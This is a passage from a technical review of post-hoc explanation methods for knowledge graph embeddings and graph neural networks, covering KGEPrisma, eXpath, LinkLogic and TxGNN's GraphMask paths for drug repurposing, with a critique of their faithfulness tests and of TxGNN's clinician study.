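Kelpie lists training facts, but the reader has to work out how they lead to the prediction. KGEPrisma and eXpath, two other post-hoc methods for embedding models, look for a general pattern behind the facts, such as "a parent's spouse is usually a parent too". The pattern suggests why a fact could matter, but a pattern can hold throughout the graph without influencing the model.

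### Five steps from vectors to a rule

In *From Latent to Lucid*, Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2026) base KGEPrisma on the assumption that things with similar vectors behave alike in the graph. An example prediction is (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart).

First, KGEPrisma joins the three vectors of the prediction into one long vector, does the same for every training fact, and picks the 40 closest facts. One of them might be (John Lennon, parent, Freddie Lennon).

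Second, it keeps the neighbouring pairs that the predicted relation connects, such as John and Freddie, as positive examples. It makes a negative example from each pair by replacing one of the two entities with a random one, which might give John and Moses.

Third, KGEPrisma follows the chains of facts that start or end at either member of a pair, and replaces the names along each chain with classes. John's parent is Julia and Julia's spouse is Freddie, so this chain becomes the pattern parent(Head, Person) and spouse(Person, Tail). KGEPrisma then computes each pattern's frequency. If 2 of the 40 chains around John and Freddie have this pattern, its frequency is 0.05. The longest chains had one, two or three facts, depending on the graph.

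Fourth, it weighs the patterns. Frequency alone is a poor guide, because nearly everyone in the graph has a gender, so gender(Head, Gender) turns up around John and Freddie and around John and Moses alike. KGEPrisma therefore trains a surrogate, a small and simpler model, to tell positive pairs from negative ones by their pattern frequencies, and ranks the patterns by how much they help. Pairs closer to the prediction count for more, with a weight of

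$$\alpha = \exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. With $\sigma = 1$, a pair at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a pair at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02. Wehner and colleagues tried three surrogates, one made of decision trees, a linear one (K-Lasso), and one that can also pick up non-linear relationships (HSIC-Lasso).

The fifth step puts names back into the best patterns, in one of three ways:

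| Form | Explanation of (Maria, parent, Leopold) |
|---|---|
| Rule | If Maria has a parent and that person's spouse is Leopold, then Leopold is Maria's parent. |
| Example | Maria's parent is Anna, and Anna's spouse is Leopold. |
| Analogy | John Lennon's parent is Julia, Julia's spouse is Freddie, and Freddie is John's parent. |

A reader can test the rule against general knowledge, and will probably think of stepparents as an exception. The example consists of facts about Maria's own family that the reader can look up. The analogy contains no facts about her family, so its value depends on whether the Lennons are a fair comparison. The first four steps don't examine the facts around Maria and Leopold. If the graph doesn't record Anna's marriage, KGEPrisma can still produce the rule and the analogy, but not an example to support them.

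Wehner and colleagues use a rule, an example and an analogy to explain a prediction in WN18RR, a graph of English word meanings. TransE predicted that Treponemataceae is a kind of "bacteria family". The example shows that Treponemataceae belongs to the order Spirochaetales, which belongs to the division Eubacteria, and that the graph lists "bacteria family" as another member of that division. The analogy shows Bacillaceae in the same position. The rule may well confuse a microbiologist because it labels the order and the division as animals, which is their class in the graph. Wehner and colleagues expect the three forms together to increase trust in a prediction, but they did not test them with users.

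A bigger concern is that the surrogate is not trained on the model's scores. It learns to separate stored facts from made-up ones, and both labels come from the graph. The model's vectors only determine which facts count as neighbours and how much weight they get. If DistMult ranked Leopold first for some unrelated reason, the same neighbours would still produce the rule about a parent's spouse. Wehner and colleagues argue that the neighbours are the facts the model has learned to treat alike, so whatever they share should be what the model relies on. This argument depends on the assumption about nearby vectors.

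### When close vectors have little in common

*Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this assumption. The researchers measured the similarity of two entities as the fraction of their distinct facts in the graph that they share. If Bob and Julie both play the guitar but have different home towns and friends, they share one of five distinct facts and have a similarity of 0.2. For each entity, the researchers listed the most similar entities in the graph and the closest ones in the vector space, then scored the overlap between the two lists. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and matches near the top count for more.

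On FB15k-237, the score for the top ten was 0.18 for TransE, 0.25 for DistMult and 0.37 for ConvE. Scores also varied a lot between kinds of entity. For baseball players, ConvE scored 0.60 and TransE only 0.15. Accuracy in link prediction did not reliably indicate that a model's neighbours resemble each other.

This test is stricter than is necessary for KGEPrisma. Maria Mozart and John Lennon share hardly any facts, but their families have the same shape, and the third step records only the shape. The low scores therefore don't refute the assumption, but they do show that vectors can be close for reasons other than shared facts. An explanation can go wrong when those reasons have nothing to do with the prediction. For example, two drugs might have similar vectors because they have the same side effects, even though they treat their diseases in quite different ways. KGEPrisma would still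 find some pattern that separates true pairs from random ones, and would present it in the same form as a good explanation.

Méroué and colleagues found that retraining the model with another random seed also changes the neighbours. Wehner and colleagues argue that KGEPrisma is robust because similar predictions have overlapping neighbours, but that argument applies to two predictions by one trained model. They acknowledge that too large a neighbourhood adds noise, that the method doesn't suit models with non-Euclidean spaces, and that it misses whatever a model learns from text.

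### A removal test with a control

To test faithfulness, Wehner and colleagues took 30 predictions that a model ranked first, removed the explanations of all 30 from the training data, and retrained the model. They did this ten times for each combination of model and graph. As controls, they also retrained with nothing removed and with random nearby facts removed. The Kelpie tests lacked these controls. The table gives the MRR after retraining (lower is better) for five of the nine combinations, with HSIC-Lasso as KGEPrisma's surrogate. Kinship is a small graph of family relations.

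| Removed facts | TransE, FB15k-237 | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, WN18RR | TransE, Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Random nearby | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| AnyBURL explainer | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Data Poisoning | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Kelpie | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| KGEPrisma | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

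The first row gives a baseline that matters for every test of this kind. Retraining with nothing removed pushed 22% of DistMult's predictions on FB15k-237 out of first place, and 29% of ConvE's. In the original Kelpie experiments, three methods each reached the same 29% for ConvE. The training settings may differ, but the match strengthens the suspicion that those methods had found nothing the predictions depended on.

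KGEPrisma did best in three of the five columns. Kelpie and Data Poisoning were far better at explaining TransE on Kinship because they reliably found the inverse of the predicted fact. The table leaves out DistMult on WN18RR, where the AnyBURL explainer came first with 0.22 and KGEPrisma's three versions ranged from 0.26 to 0.38.

No method could explain TransE's predictions on FB15k-237. Most of them connected an entity to itself, such as Kansas City to Kansas City. TransE scores a triple by the length of head plus relation minus tail, which leaves only the relation's vector when head and tail are the same. If that vector is short, every entity is a good match for itself, whatever else the graph contains, so facts about Kansas City can't explain the prediction.

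The MRR of 0.00 for DistMult is almost too good. It means the correct answers typically fell to around 200th place or further, whereas in the later Kelpie test most predictions stayed in first place. One possible cause is that KGEPrisma removed more facts, since it returns every match for a pattern. To explain why an actor's net worth is in US dollars, it gave six facts, covering three films and the currency of each film's budget, while Kelpie uses at most four. The results tables do not give the number of facts each method removed, so it is unclear how much of KGEPrisma's lead comes from better choices and how much from longer explanations.

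Wehner and colleagues call the film explanation sensible. They dismiss the AnyBURL explainer's alternative, that the actor shared an award nomination with Bill Hader, as irrelevant. This is a judgement of plausibility, and a model could easily predict an actor's currency from a fellow nominee's.

KGEPrisma is fast because it requires no retraining. On Kinship, it was roughly 50 to 200 times faster than Kelpie and 10 to 20 times faster than the AnyBURL explainer, which runs for a fixed time. Kinship is the smallest of the three graphs, and the search for chains slows down when entities have many facts.

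### eXpath: patterns that connect both ends

*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) first searches the graph for possible explanations, then uses the model to filter them. The paper's motivating example is a graph of chemical materials, in which a model predicts that a compound is synthesized using the solvent dichloromethane. Kelpie would explain this prediction with single properties of the compound, but a materials expert would rather see that the compound and solvent share a substructure, or that the paper reporting the compound also reports another material made in the same solvent.

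eXpath collects all chains of up to three facts between the head and the tail, and drops the names in between. The chain from Maria through Anna to Leopold becomes "parent, spouse". It then checks whether the model needs the relations at both ends. Like Kelpie, it trains a copy of the head's vector, here without any of Maria's "parent" facts, and computes

$$\text{relevance} = 1 - \frac{f(h', t)}{f(h, t)}$$

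where $h'$ is the copy. If the score drops from 10 to 6, the relevance is 0.4. eXpath does the same for Leopold's "spouse" facts, and keeps the chain only if both values are positive.

A surviving chain becomes a closed path rule, so called because the chain and the predicted link form a loop. Here the rule is "if X's parent has the spouse Y, then Y is X's parent". eXpath lowers a rule's confidence more when fewer cases support it, because such a rule may hold by coincidence. If the rule holds for 80 of 100 pairs, eXpath multiplies the raw confidence of 0.8 by 80/(80 + 10) to get 0.71. If it holds for only 4 of 5 pairs, the raw confidence is the same, but the factor is 4/14 and the result is 0.23.

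Property transition rules infer one property of an entity from another, as in "a film in the genre anime comes from Japan", without needing a chain between head and tail. eXpath accepts them based on their statistics in the graph, without the relevance check.

To choose facts, it combines the confidences $c_i$ of all rules that contain a given fact:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)$$

The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, reflects how large a part the fact plays in the rule. In one case from the eXpath paper, ConvE predicted that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. The fact that the film's language is Japanese appears in four rules, with raw confidences of 0.67, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.12. If each rule counted in full ($w_i = 1$), the fact would score 0.84. eXpath returns the highest-scoring facts, four at most, with the rules that support them.

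The same case shows that a rule's confidence can reveal little about a model. The AnyBURL explainer chose the fact that the film is an anime, which is supported by a rule with a confidence of 0.85. Removing this fact did not affect the prediction, whereas removing the fact about the language lowered the MRR by 73%.

eXpath's rules also go further than its tests. The tests remove only the selected facts, all of which mention the head or the tail. In a chain of three facts, the middle one appears in the rule but never among the removed facts. The rule gives a pharmacologist the connection that Kelpie leaves out, and for that middle step there is only the graph's statistics to go on.

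### What the 20% and the 61.4% measure

Sun and colleagues tested ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on four graphs, using 100 well-ranked predictions for each combination of model and graph. They removed up to four facts per prediction, retrained the model, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how far Hits@1 and MRR fell, averaged over all 12 combinations.

| Method | Fall in Hits@1 | Fall in MRR |
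|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| eXpath | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| Better of the two | 82.6% | 70.9% |

The reported gain of about 20% on both measures compares the last row with the first. For each prediction, the last row uses whichever explanation worsened the result more after retraining. Picking the better of two attempts raises the score even if the methods differ only by luck, so the fair comparison would be with the better of two Kelpie runs. On its own, eXpath beats Kelpie by 13.6% on Hits@1 and 12.4% on MRR.

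The time saving applies only when eXpath is run alone. It took 25.6 seconds per prediction, 61.4% less than Kelpie's 66.4 seconds. Getting the 20% improvement requires running both methods, which takes about 92 seconds per prediction, and then retraining the model to find out which explanation was better.

Two of the four graphs, FB15k and WN18, also contain many facts in both directions, so an explanation may just restate the prediction. FB15k-237 doesn't have this problem. On that graph, eXpath's lead was small for ComplEx (MRR fell by 45.2% against 43.4%) and large for ConvE (32.7% against 14.3%).

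### What a rule can express

Sun and colleagues left out one kind of rule at a time and found that closed paths mattered more on average, but dropping the property rules did more harm on FB15k-237. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Galárraga, 2023) had already pointed in this direction. It compared rules that contain only variables, such as "people live where they were born", with rules that may name particular entities, such as "people with English nationality speak English".

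Galárraga's surrogate learns from the model's own scores. A threshold labels facts true or false based on these scores, a program mines rules that reproduce the labels, and a regression assigns a weight to each rule. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, rules without entity names covered 18 relations, and allowing names raised this to 58. Also learning separate rules for groups of facts with similar vectors raised it to 130. The surrogate's ability to separate facts labeled true from those labeled false rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two other graphs, Galárraga found no usable rules without names.

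The drawback is the number of rules, which for TransE grew from about 1,000 to 193,000. Even a rule that matches the model's outputs well only summarizes them. Galárraga notes that such rules do not reveal causes, and they are also much weaker than sound rules, whose conclusions the model is certain to predict.

One of the rules for ComplEx was "if someone's profession is author, that person is male". Anyone responsible for the model would want to know about this bias, but a rule can only express it by naming the profession. KGEPrisma replaces "author" with its class, which leaves "if someone has a profession". That condition holds for men and women alike, so the surrogate would give it little weight and the bias would probably go unnoticed. eXpath could state the bias as a property transition rule. An expert who finds no bias in a list of rules should check whether the method could have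 shown one before concluding that the model is unbiased.

### Family relations with known answers

The benchmark in *LinkLogic* covers 6,260 parent facts and avoids retraining by defining the correct explanations in advance. For a fact such as (Maria, parent, Leopold), a chain through a sibling with the same parents is conclusive and receives twice as much credit as a chain through the other parent's marriage. Single facts from these chains also count.

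The paper also proposes an explanation method of the same name, which uses the model's scores. It shifts the vectors of Maria and Leopold by small random amounts 1,000 times and records how the scores of the prediction and nearby chains change. A regression then gives a weight to the chains that best account for the changes in the prediction's score. For Maria and Leopold, these chains accounted for 70% of the variation in that score. Across true facts of all kinds, the average was 29%, so on average the explanations left most of the variation unexplained.

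In one experiment on 895 parent facts, LinkLogic was allowed to use the inverse of the prediction, which in the Mozart example is that Leopold has the child Maria. It ranked the inverse first in 95% of cases, with a weight of 0.98 in the Mozart example. The main benchmark excludes the inverse because it merely restates the prediction. Without it, LinkLogic ranked the chain through Anna first, with a weight of 0.55. The model itself had not changed, so it presumably still relied on the inverse. An explanation can therefore get full marks on the benchmark while omitting what may well be the model's main evidence.

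The paper also contains a real case in which the benchmark would penalize a faithful explanation for including a false statement. The original data have no relation for siblings. To explain the prediction that Edith Frank is Anne Frank's parent, LinkLogic returned the "fact" that Anne was the spouse of her sister Margot. It could do so because it also considers links that are missing from the graph but that the model scores highly. The paper hypothesizes that the model had used "spouse", which, like "sibling", holds in both directions, as a substitute for the missing relation. There were ten such cases, and after retraining with a sibling relation, the model assigned six of them correctly. The false spouse link is the most useful part of the explanation for anyone who wants to know what the model has learned.

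### Coordinates with names

Another approach is to make the vectors themselves readable. A direction through the vector space can separate, say, people born in Europe from everyone else, even though a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues use such directions in a method called InterpretE.

The user picks the aspects that matter, such as gender, continent of birth or a particular prize. For each aspect, InterpretE trains a classifier that finds the flat boundary in the vector space that best separates entities with the property from those without. An entity's signed distance from the boundary becomes its new coordinate. In two dimensions, the formula for "born in Europe" might be $u_1 - u_2 + 0.5$. A person at (2, 1) then gets 1.5, which is on the "born in Europe" side, and a person at (0, 2) gets −1.5, which is on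 the other side. If the user picks three aspects, InterpretE replaces a vector of several hundred numbers with three numbers, one for each aspect.

How well this works depends on the aspect. Jain and colleagues scored how well the classifiers agreed with the graph on entities held back from training, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gender in YAGO3-10 scored at least 0.99 for all five embedding models they tried. Film genres in FB15k-237 scored between 0.65 and 0.72. The selection process favours properties that many entities have, so a rare disease mechanism would be a poor candidate.

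Jain and colleagues intend the new vectors for tasks such as grouping similar entities, where a user can see which aspect brought two of them together, and not for link prediction. The vectors don't fully explain a prediction, because a score of 0.99 for gender means only that the original vectors contain that information. ComplEx may not use it when predicting who will win a prize. Testing this would require erasing the gender direction from the original vectors and checking whether the ranking of candidates changes.

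## Showing clinicians the paths behind a drug prediction: TxGNN

Kelpie, KGEPrisma and eXpath explain embedding models, whereas TxGNN is a graph neural network. Its explanations rely on being able to switch off links in the network without retraining it. In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) built TxGNN to find new uses for existing drugs, especially for diseases with no treatment. It shows clinicians paths of stored facts between a drug and a disease, and twelve medical experts tried out these paths in a small study.

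### A score that borrows from other diseases

TxGNN's medical graph has 8,063,026 links between 123,527 entities of ten types, including 17,080 diseases, 7,957 drugs and 27,671 proteins. It records 9,388 indications (a drug treats a disease) and 30,675 contraindications (a drug is unsafe for people with the disease). It has no indication for 92% of the diseases.

The network works much like R-GCN followed by DistMult, except that a final function converts the score to a likelihood between 0 and 1.

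Rare diseases tend to have few links, so their vectors contain little information. TxGNN compensates by mixing in the vectors of similar diseases. It counts the genes, symptoms, exposures and neighbouring diseases that two diseases share, and picks the diseases with the most overlap. Alzheimer's disease and Pick's disease, another form of dementia, have a similarity of 0.909 on a normalised scale where anything above 0.2 is already relatively high. The final model uses three similar diseases, according to an earlier preprint of the paper, *Zero-shot drug repurposing with geometric deep learning and clinician centered design*. Their average vector $h_{\text{sim}}$, weighted by similarity, is combined with the disease's own vector $h$:

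$$\hat{h} = c\, h_{\text{sim}} + (1 - c)\, h, \qquad c = 0.7\, e^{-0.7 n} + 0.2$$

Here $n$ is the number of drugs that the graph already links to the disease under the relation in question. The value of $c$ is 0.9 with no known drugs, 0.55 with one, and 0.22 with five. For the 92% of diseases without an indication, TxGNN therefore gives nine tenths of the weight to other diseases when predicting a treatment.

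DistMult's score splits in the same proportions because it is a sum of products. Suppose disease Y has no known drug, and drug X scores −1 with Y's own vector. X scores 3, 2 and 1 with the vectors of three similar diseases, A, B and C, which share 10, 6 and 4 neighbours with Y. Weighted by shared neighbours, the average of these scores is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The final score is 0.9 × 2.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.97, which corresponds to a likelihood of 0.88, compared with 0.27 using Y's own vector alone. Disease A contributes 1.35 of the 1.97 points, so the most informative explanation would be that X suits disease A and A resembles Y.

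Huang and colleagues point out that a model can score well in tests by taking such shortcuts. For example, if it has learned that an antidepressant treats depression, it can easily guess that the drug also treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. They therefore also tested TxGNN on nine disease areas, such as autoimmune diseases, after removing all the known drugs for the area from the training data. TxGNN beat the best of eight other methods in every area, by 0.5% to 59.3% for indications. In seven of the nine areas, the second-best method was BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

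A better test of practical value used ten drugs that regulators approved after the graph was finished. TxGNN placed two of them in the top 5% for their disease. The top 5% of 7,957 drugs is still about 400 candidates, so a clinician needs some way to sort them.

### How GraphMask switches off links

TxGNN's explanations come from GraphMask, which Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov developed for language processing in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). Huang and colleagues call GraphMask "self-explanatory", but they train it after the model is finished, so it is post-hoc in the sense used here.

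GraphMask adds a gate to every link in every layer. A small neural network looks at the messages from the two entities that the link connects and decides whether the gate is open ($z = 1$) or closed ($z = 0$). The message $m$ that passes along the link then becomes

$$\hat{m} = z\, m + (1 - z)\, b$$

An open gate lets the message through, and a closed gate replaces it with a baseline, a fixed vector $b$ that GraphMask also learns. TxGNN has one baseline for each relation and layer.

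The baseline is there because a GNN can perform badly on an entity that suddenly has fewer neighbours than usual. In the opening section's example of message passing, drug X started at 2 and received messages of 2 from protein P and −3 from drug Z, giving a new value of 1. Without the link to Z, the new value would be 4. If the baseline for "resembles" is −2.5, closing the gate gives 1.5, which is much closer to the original. GraphMask may therefore drop this link because the message from Z is hardly different from a typical "resembles" message. Having a similar drug at all may still matter a great deal for X, so a clinician who sees no "resembles" link could easily conclude, wrongly, that the similarity is unimportant.

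Training pursues two goals at once, to close as many gates as possible and to keep the predictions as they were. TxGNN's version combines them as

$$\max_{\lambda} \min_{W} \; \sum z + \lambda \left( \lVert \hat{p} - p \rVert^2 - \beta \right)$$

The first part counts the open gates. In the second, $p$ is the original likelihood, $\hat{p}$ is the likelihood with the mask, and $\beta$ is the largest acceptable squared difference between them. $W$ stands for the weights of the small network that sets the gates. Whenever the squared difference exceeds $\beta$, the penalty $\lambda$ grows until training reopens some gates. The sample settings for TxGNN's Python package on PyPI include an "allowance" of 0.005, which is presumably $\beta$. A change in likelihood from 0.90 to 0.85 would be within this limit, since its square is 0.0025, but a change to 0.80 would not. All gates start almost fully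 open, because otherwise the first mask would drop links at random and training would do little except restore them.

Huang and colleagues changed GraphMask in two ways, which the preprint explains in more detail than the published paper. GraphMask's gates are normally close to 0 or 1. On the medical graph, too many links got a 1, because a gate stayed open whenever its link affected predictions at all. TxGNN therefore uses scores spread between 0 and 1 and keeps only the links above a threshold. It also uses separate gate weights for each relation, because with shared weights all links of the same relation got similarly high scores.

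The first change makes the explanations easier to read but less complete. According to the preprint, the threshold removes many links that affect the predictions.

In the last step, TxGNN turns the mask into paths by combining the links around the drug and the disease with their scores and displaying chains that lead from one to the other. For example, a path for depression leads through HTR7, the gene for a serotonin receptor, to the drug clozapine. Users can move the threshold to see more or fewer paths. Huang and colleagues chose paths over other displays after a design study with users that produced the tool DrugExplorer.

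### One mask for each prediction, or one for all

GNNExplainer, an earlier and widely used method, learns a new mask for every prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small part of the graph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the objective as

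$$\max_{G_S} \; \text{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y \mid G_c) - H(Y \mid G_S)$$

$Y$ is the prediction, $G_c$ is everything in the graph that the network uses to compute it, and $G_S$ is the part that serves as the explanation. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained network, so the best explanation is the part of the graph that gives the prediction the lowest entropy. For a yes-or-no question, a likelihood of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a likelihood of 0.6 has 0.97 bits, so a subgraph that lowers the likelihood from 0.9 to 0.6 is a poor explanation. A subgraph that raises it to 0.99 (0.08 bits) counts as better than one that reproduces the original 0.9. GraphMask, by contrast, penalises large deviations in both directions.

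A graph with only twenty links has more than a million possible subgraphs, so GNNExplainer can't try them all. Instead, it gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with penalties for keeping many links and for weights far from 0 or 1.

A mask made for a single prediction is chosen with the answer already known, so it can leave out links that the model used. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov call this hindsight bias and demonstrate it with a counting task. Each graph has a centre with 6 to 12 coloured links, and a small R-GCN has to predict whether one colour, such as black, occurs more often than another, such as blue. The network can only do this by counting all the links of both colours, so a faithful explanation contains exactly those links. But if there are four black links and two blue ones, a mask that keeps only one black link also gives the right answer,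 because one is more than zero.

| Method | Kept links that the network uses | Used links that the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| Search for the largest removable set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GraphMask, separate mask for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, shared rule for all graphs | 98.8% | 100% |

GraphMask avoids the problem by learning one rule from many examples and applying it to new ones. The rule is applied to each link without using the final answer. In a second test, on a network that answers questions about documents, GNNExplainer gave the first layer only 4.3% of the total importance, but switching off that layer reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points, more than switching off any other layer did. GraphMask kept most of its links there.

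This is a good argument for using GraphMask in medicine. If drug X is connected to disease Y both through a protein and through a similar drug, a mask fitted to that one prediction could drop either route. However, the counting task did not cover TxGNN's modified gates. The question-answering network also included the question in every entity's starting vector, so its gates could depend on the question, whereas TxGNN computes its vectors from the graph alone, before anyone asks about a particular drug and disease. TxGNN's gates depend only on those vectors, so a given link has the same score in every query about indications. The software instructions on PyPI fit this reading, since they show how to train one mask for the relation "indication" and save the scores in a single file.

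The mask is a global explanation in the sense defined in the opening section, because it identifies links that matter for predicting indications in general. The path on the screen is specific to the query only because it must connect the disease and drug in that query. A link on the path may have a score of 0.9 because of its effect on predictions for other diseases.

### What the fidelity test covers

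Huang and colleagues checked that the mask is faithful by running TxGNN with only part of the graph. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which shows how well a model separates true drug–disease pairs from false ones. A perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores about the fraction of test pairs that are true, so 0.5 if half are true.

| Links in use | Share of all links | AUPRC |
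|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Importance above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Importance below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

The mask clearly separates useful links from useless ones. With the 14.9% of links that the mask keeps, TxGNN performs almost as well as with the whole graph, and with only the remaining links it performs badly. Part of this result is unsurprising, because GraphMask is trained to keep the predictions stable with few links. The paper's main text doesn't report performance with a random 14.9% of the links, which would show how much of the performance remains when links are removed at random.

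The test provides much less evidence about the paths that clinicians see. In a graph of 8,063,026 links, 14.9% is about 1.2 million, while a path has perhaps three or four. Removing every path on the screen from the set of important links would hardly change the AUPRC over all test pairs. The paper's additional tests, which insert or delete top-ranked links, also use percentages of the graph, and even 1% is about 80,000 links. When Huang and colleagues made random changes to the graph, TxGNN's scores remained more stable than those of GNNExplainer and two other methods. This is reassuring after the instability that Méroué and colleagues found in embedding models, but a stable score can still be irrelevant to a particular query.

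AUPRC also measures accuracy across many predictions, so it could stay about the same even if the masked model got one drug wrong that the full model had right, and another right that the full model had wrong.

A more direct test would take little compute, because the GNN wouldn't need retraining. One could close the gates along the displayed paths, recompute the likelihood for that drug and disease, and compare the change with the effect of closing the same number of other links nearby. If the likelihood for zolpidem stays at 0.92 without its displayed paths, the prediction doesn't depend on them. Such tests have weaknesses too, because a network may behave oddly on a graph with unusual gaps, but they would at least examine the explanation the clinician reads.

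### The borrowing lies outside the mask

The methods section also describes no gate for the step that mixes in similar diseases, a gap in the mask that the fidelity test cannot reveal. According to that section, GraphMask's gates act on the messages between neighbours, and the resulting vectors then go through the mixing step before DistMult computes the new likelihood. TxGNN chooses the similar diseases, weights them and sets $c$ by counting links in the graph, and closing a gate doesn't change those counts.

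A link between disease Y and a gene can therefore affect the prediction in two ways. It carries a message, which the mask can switch off, and it helps determine which diseases count as similar to Y, which the mask can't change. GraphMask could give such a link an importance near zero even though the link is why TxGNN used information from disease A rather than another disease.

The borrowed vectors do depend on the mask, since the network computes them from masked messages. If X scores well because it treats A, the links around A should get high importance. But the displayed paths start at Y. Since Y and A share neighbours, the graph will usually contain a path from Y through a shared gene to A and on to the drug, and the screen may show it. Even then, it would look like any other biological path, and the clinician could not tell from it that TxGNN took nine tenths of the disease vector from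 A and two other diseases.

One of the paper's case studies may be an example. For a rare disorder of water balance (nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis), TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite fifth. The path runs from the disorder through the gene AVPR2, congestive heart failure and the gene NPR1 to the drug. Heart failure may well be one of the diseases from which TxGNN borrowed, but the paper doesn't list those diseases.

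TxGNN could easily close this gap. Because the score is a weighted sum, it could show exactly how much each similar disease contributes, as in the example where A accounted for 1.35 of 1.97 points. The interface that Huang and colleagues describe has the paths, a list of predictions, a threshold control and a map of the drugs' vectors, but no such breakdown. A clinician could probably judge "this drug ranks high because it suits heart failure, and TxGNN rates your patient's disease as similar" more easily than a chain of four links.

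### Twelve experts, sixteen predictions

For the user study, Huang and colleagues recruited five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each participant judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, of which 12 were right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the paths for some predictions, and only the prediction and its likelihood for the others. The order of predictions and conditions varied at random.

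| | Without paths | With paths | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.2% | 79.2% | +46% (p = 0.0443) |
| Confidence | 2.38 | 3.54 | +49% (p = 0.0041) |
| Time per prediction | 18.4 s | 58.3 s | about three times as long (p = 0.0014) |

The 46% increase in accuracy is relative. The absolute gain is 25 percentage points, which is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level. Huang and colleagues did not adjust for testing several measures. The simplest correction for three measures would require a p-value below 0.017, which the results for confidence and time would meet but the result for accuracy would not.

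A participant who agreed with TxGNN every time would have scored 75%, because 12 of the 16 predictions were right. The experts scored slightly higher than that with the paths and much lower without them, so they must have rejected many correct predictions when they had no paths to look at. This is understandable, since 8 of the 12 experts said they would not rely on predictions without explanations. Much or even most of the improvement could come simply from the experts being more willing to agree.

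Suppose that half of the 192 judgements were made with paths, and that a quarter of those concerned wrong predictions. An accuracy of 79.2% then means 76 correct answers out of 96. The experts could have reached that accuracy by accepting all 72 right predictions and rejecting only 4 of the 24 wrong ones, or by accepting 60 of the right ones and rejecting 16 of the wrong ones. In the first case, the paths would have led the experts to accept nearly every prediction, including 20 wrong ones. In the second, the paths would have helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

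The results for the four wrong predictions would settle this, but the main text doesn't report them separately. It reports that the paths increased confidence in correct predictions ($t(11) = 3.64$, $p < 0.01$), but gives no matching figure for the wrong ones. The preprint makes the stronger claim that participants distinguished accurate from inaccurate predictions more effectively, but it again cites only the overall accuracy.

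Time is another possible cause. Experts spent almost a minute on each prediction with the paths, up from 18 seconds without them, and thinking about a drug for three times as long may improve their judgment. The paper's introduction lists time efficiency among the strengths of the explanations, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It would have helped to include a third condition that showed participants real paths between the drug and the disease that the mask had scored as unimportant. If accuracy had risen just as much, the mask would have added nothing beyond the graph itself.

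Eleven of the twelve participants found the predictions and explanations valuable, and some said the paths helped them examine molecular targets and think about side effects. These are good reasons to show paths, whether or not the paths are faithful to how the model made its predictions. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, neither user satisfaction nor better decisions can establish that an explanation is faithful. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one.

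### Zolpidem and tretinoin

The paper also works through individual predictions. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder that results from mutations in the gene EHMT1, TxGNN ranked zolpidem first, with a likelihood of 0.917. Zolpidem is a sleeping pill, which makes it a surprising choice for children with delayed speech and weak muscles. TxGNN showed two paths:

- Kleefstra syndrome, intellectual disability, autism susceptibility, GABA-A receptor gene, zolpidem
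- Kleefstra syndrome, EHMT1, prefrontal cortex, GABA-A receptor gene, zolpidem

(The paper's figure gives the receptor gene as GABRA1 and its text as GABRG2. Both code for parts of the same receptor.)

Huang and colleagues interpret this to mean that zolpidem might reduce susceptibility to autism and improve the function of the prefrontal cortex, but the links don't state either effect. The second path records that zolpidem acts on the receptor and that EHMT1 and the receptor gene are both active in the prefrontal cortex, as are thousands of other genes. It doesn't record whether the drug strengthens or weakens the receptor's activity, or which of the two would help. One could use the same links to argue that a sedative would make an underactive brain worse.

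According to anecdotal reports and some clinical studies, zolpidem has temporarily improved speech, movement and alertness in some people with severe brain injuries or neurodevelopmental disorders. Huang and colleagues collected this evidence after TxGNN had made its prediction, and it makes the prediction worth examining further. But this paradoxical effect, the main medical argument for zolpidem, does not appear in either path.

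The second example is tretinoin, an acne drug derived from vitamin A, which TxGNN ranked first for Ehlers–Danlos syndrome with a likelihood of 0.951. The syndrome affects connective tissue and leads to poor wound healing and unusual scars. One path goes from the syndrome to the collagen gene COL1A2, then through blood vessel development to the gene ALDH1A2 and tretinoin. The other goes from COL1A2 through another collagen protein and albumin to tretinoin.

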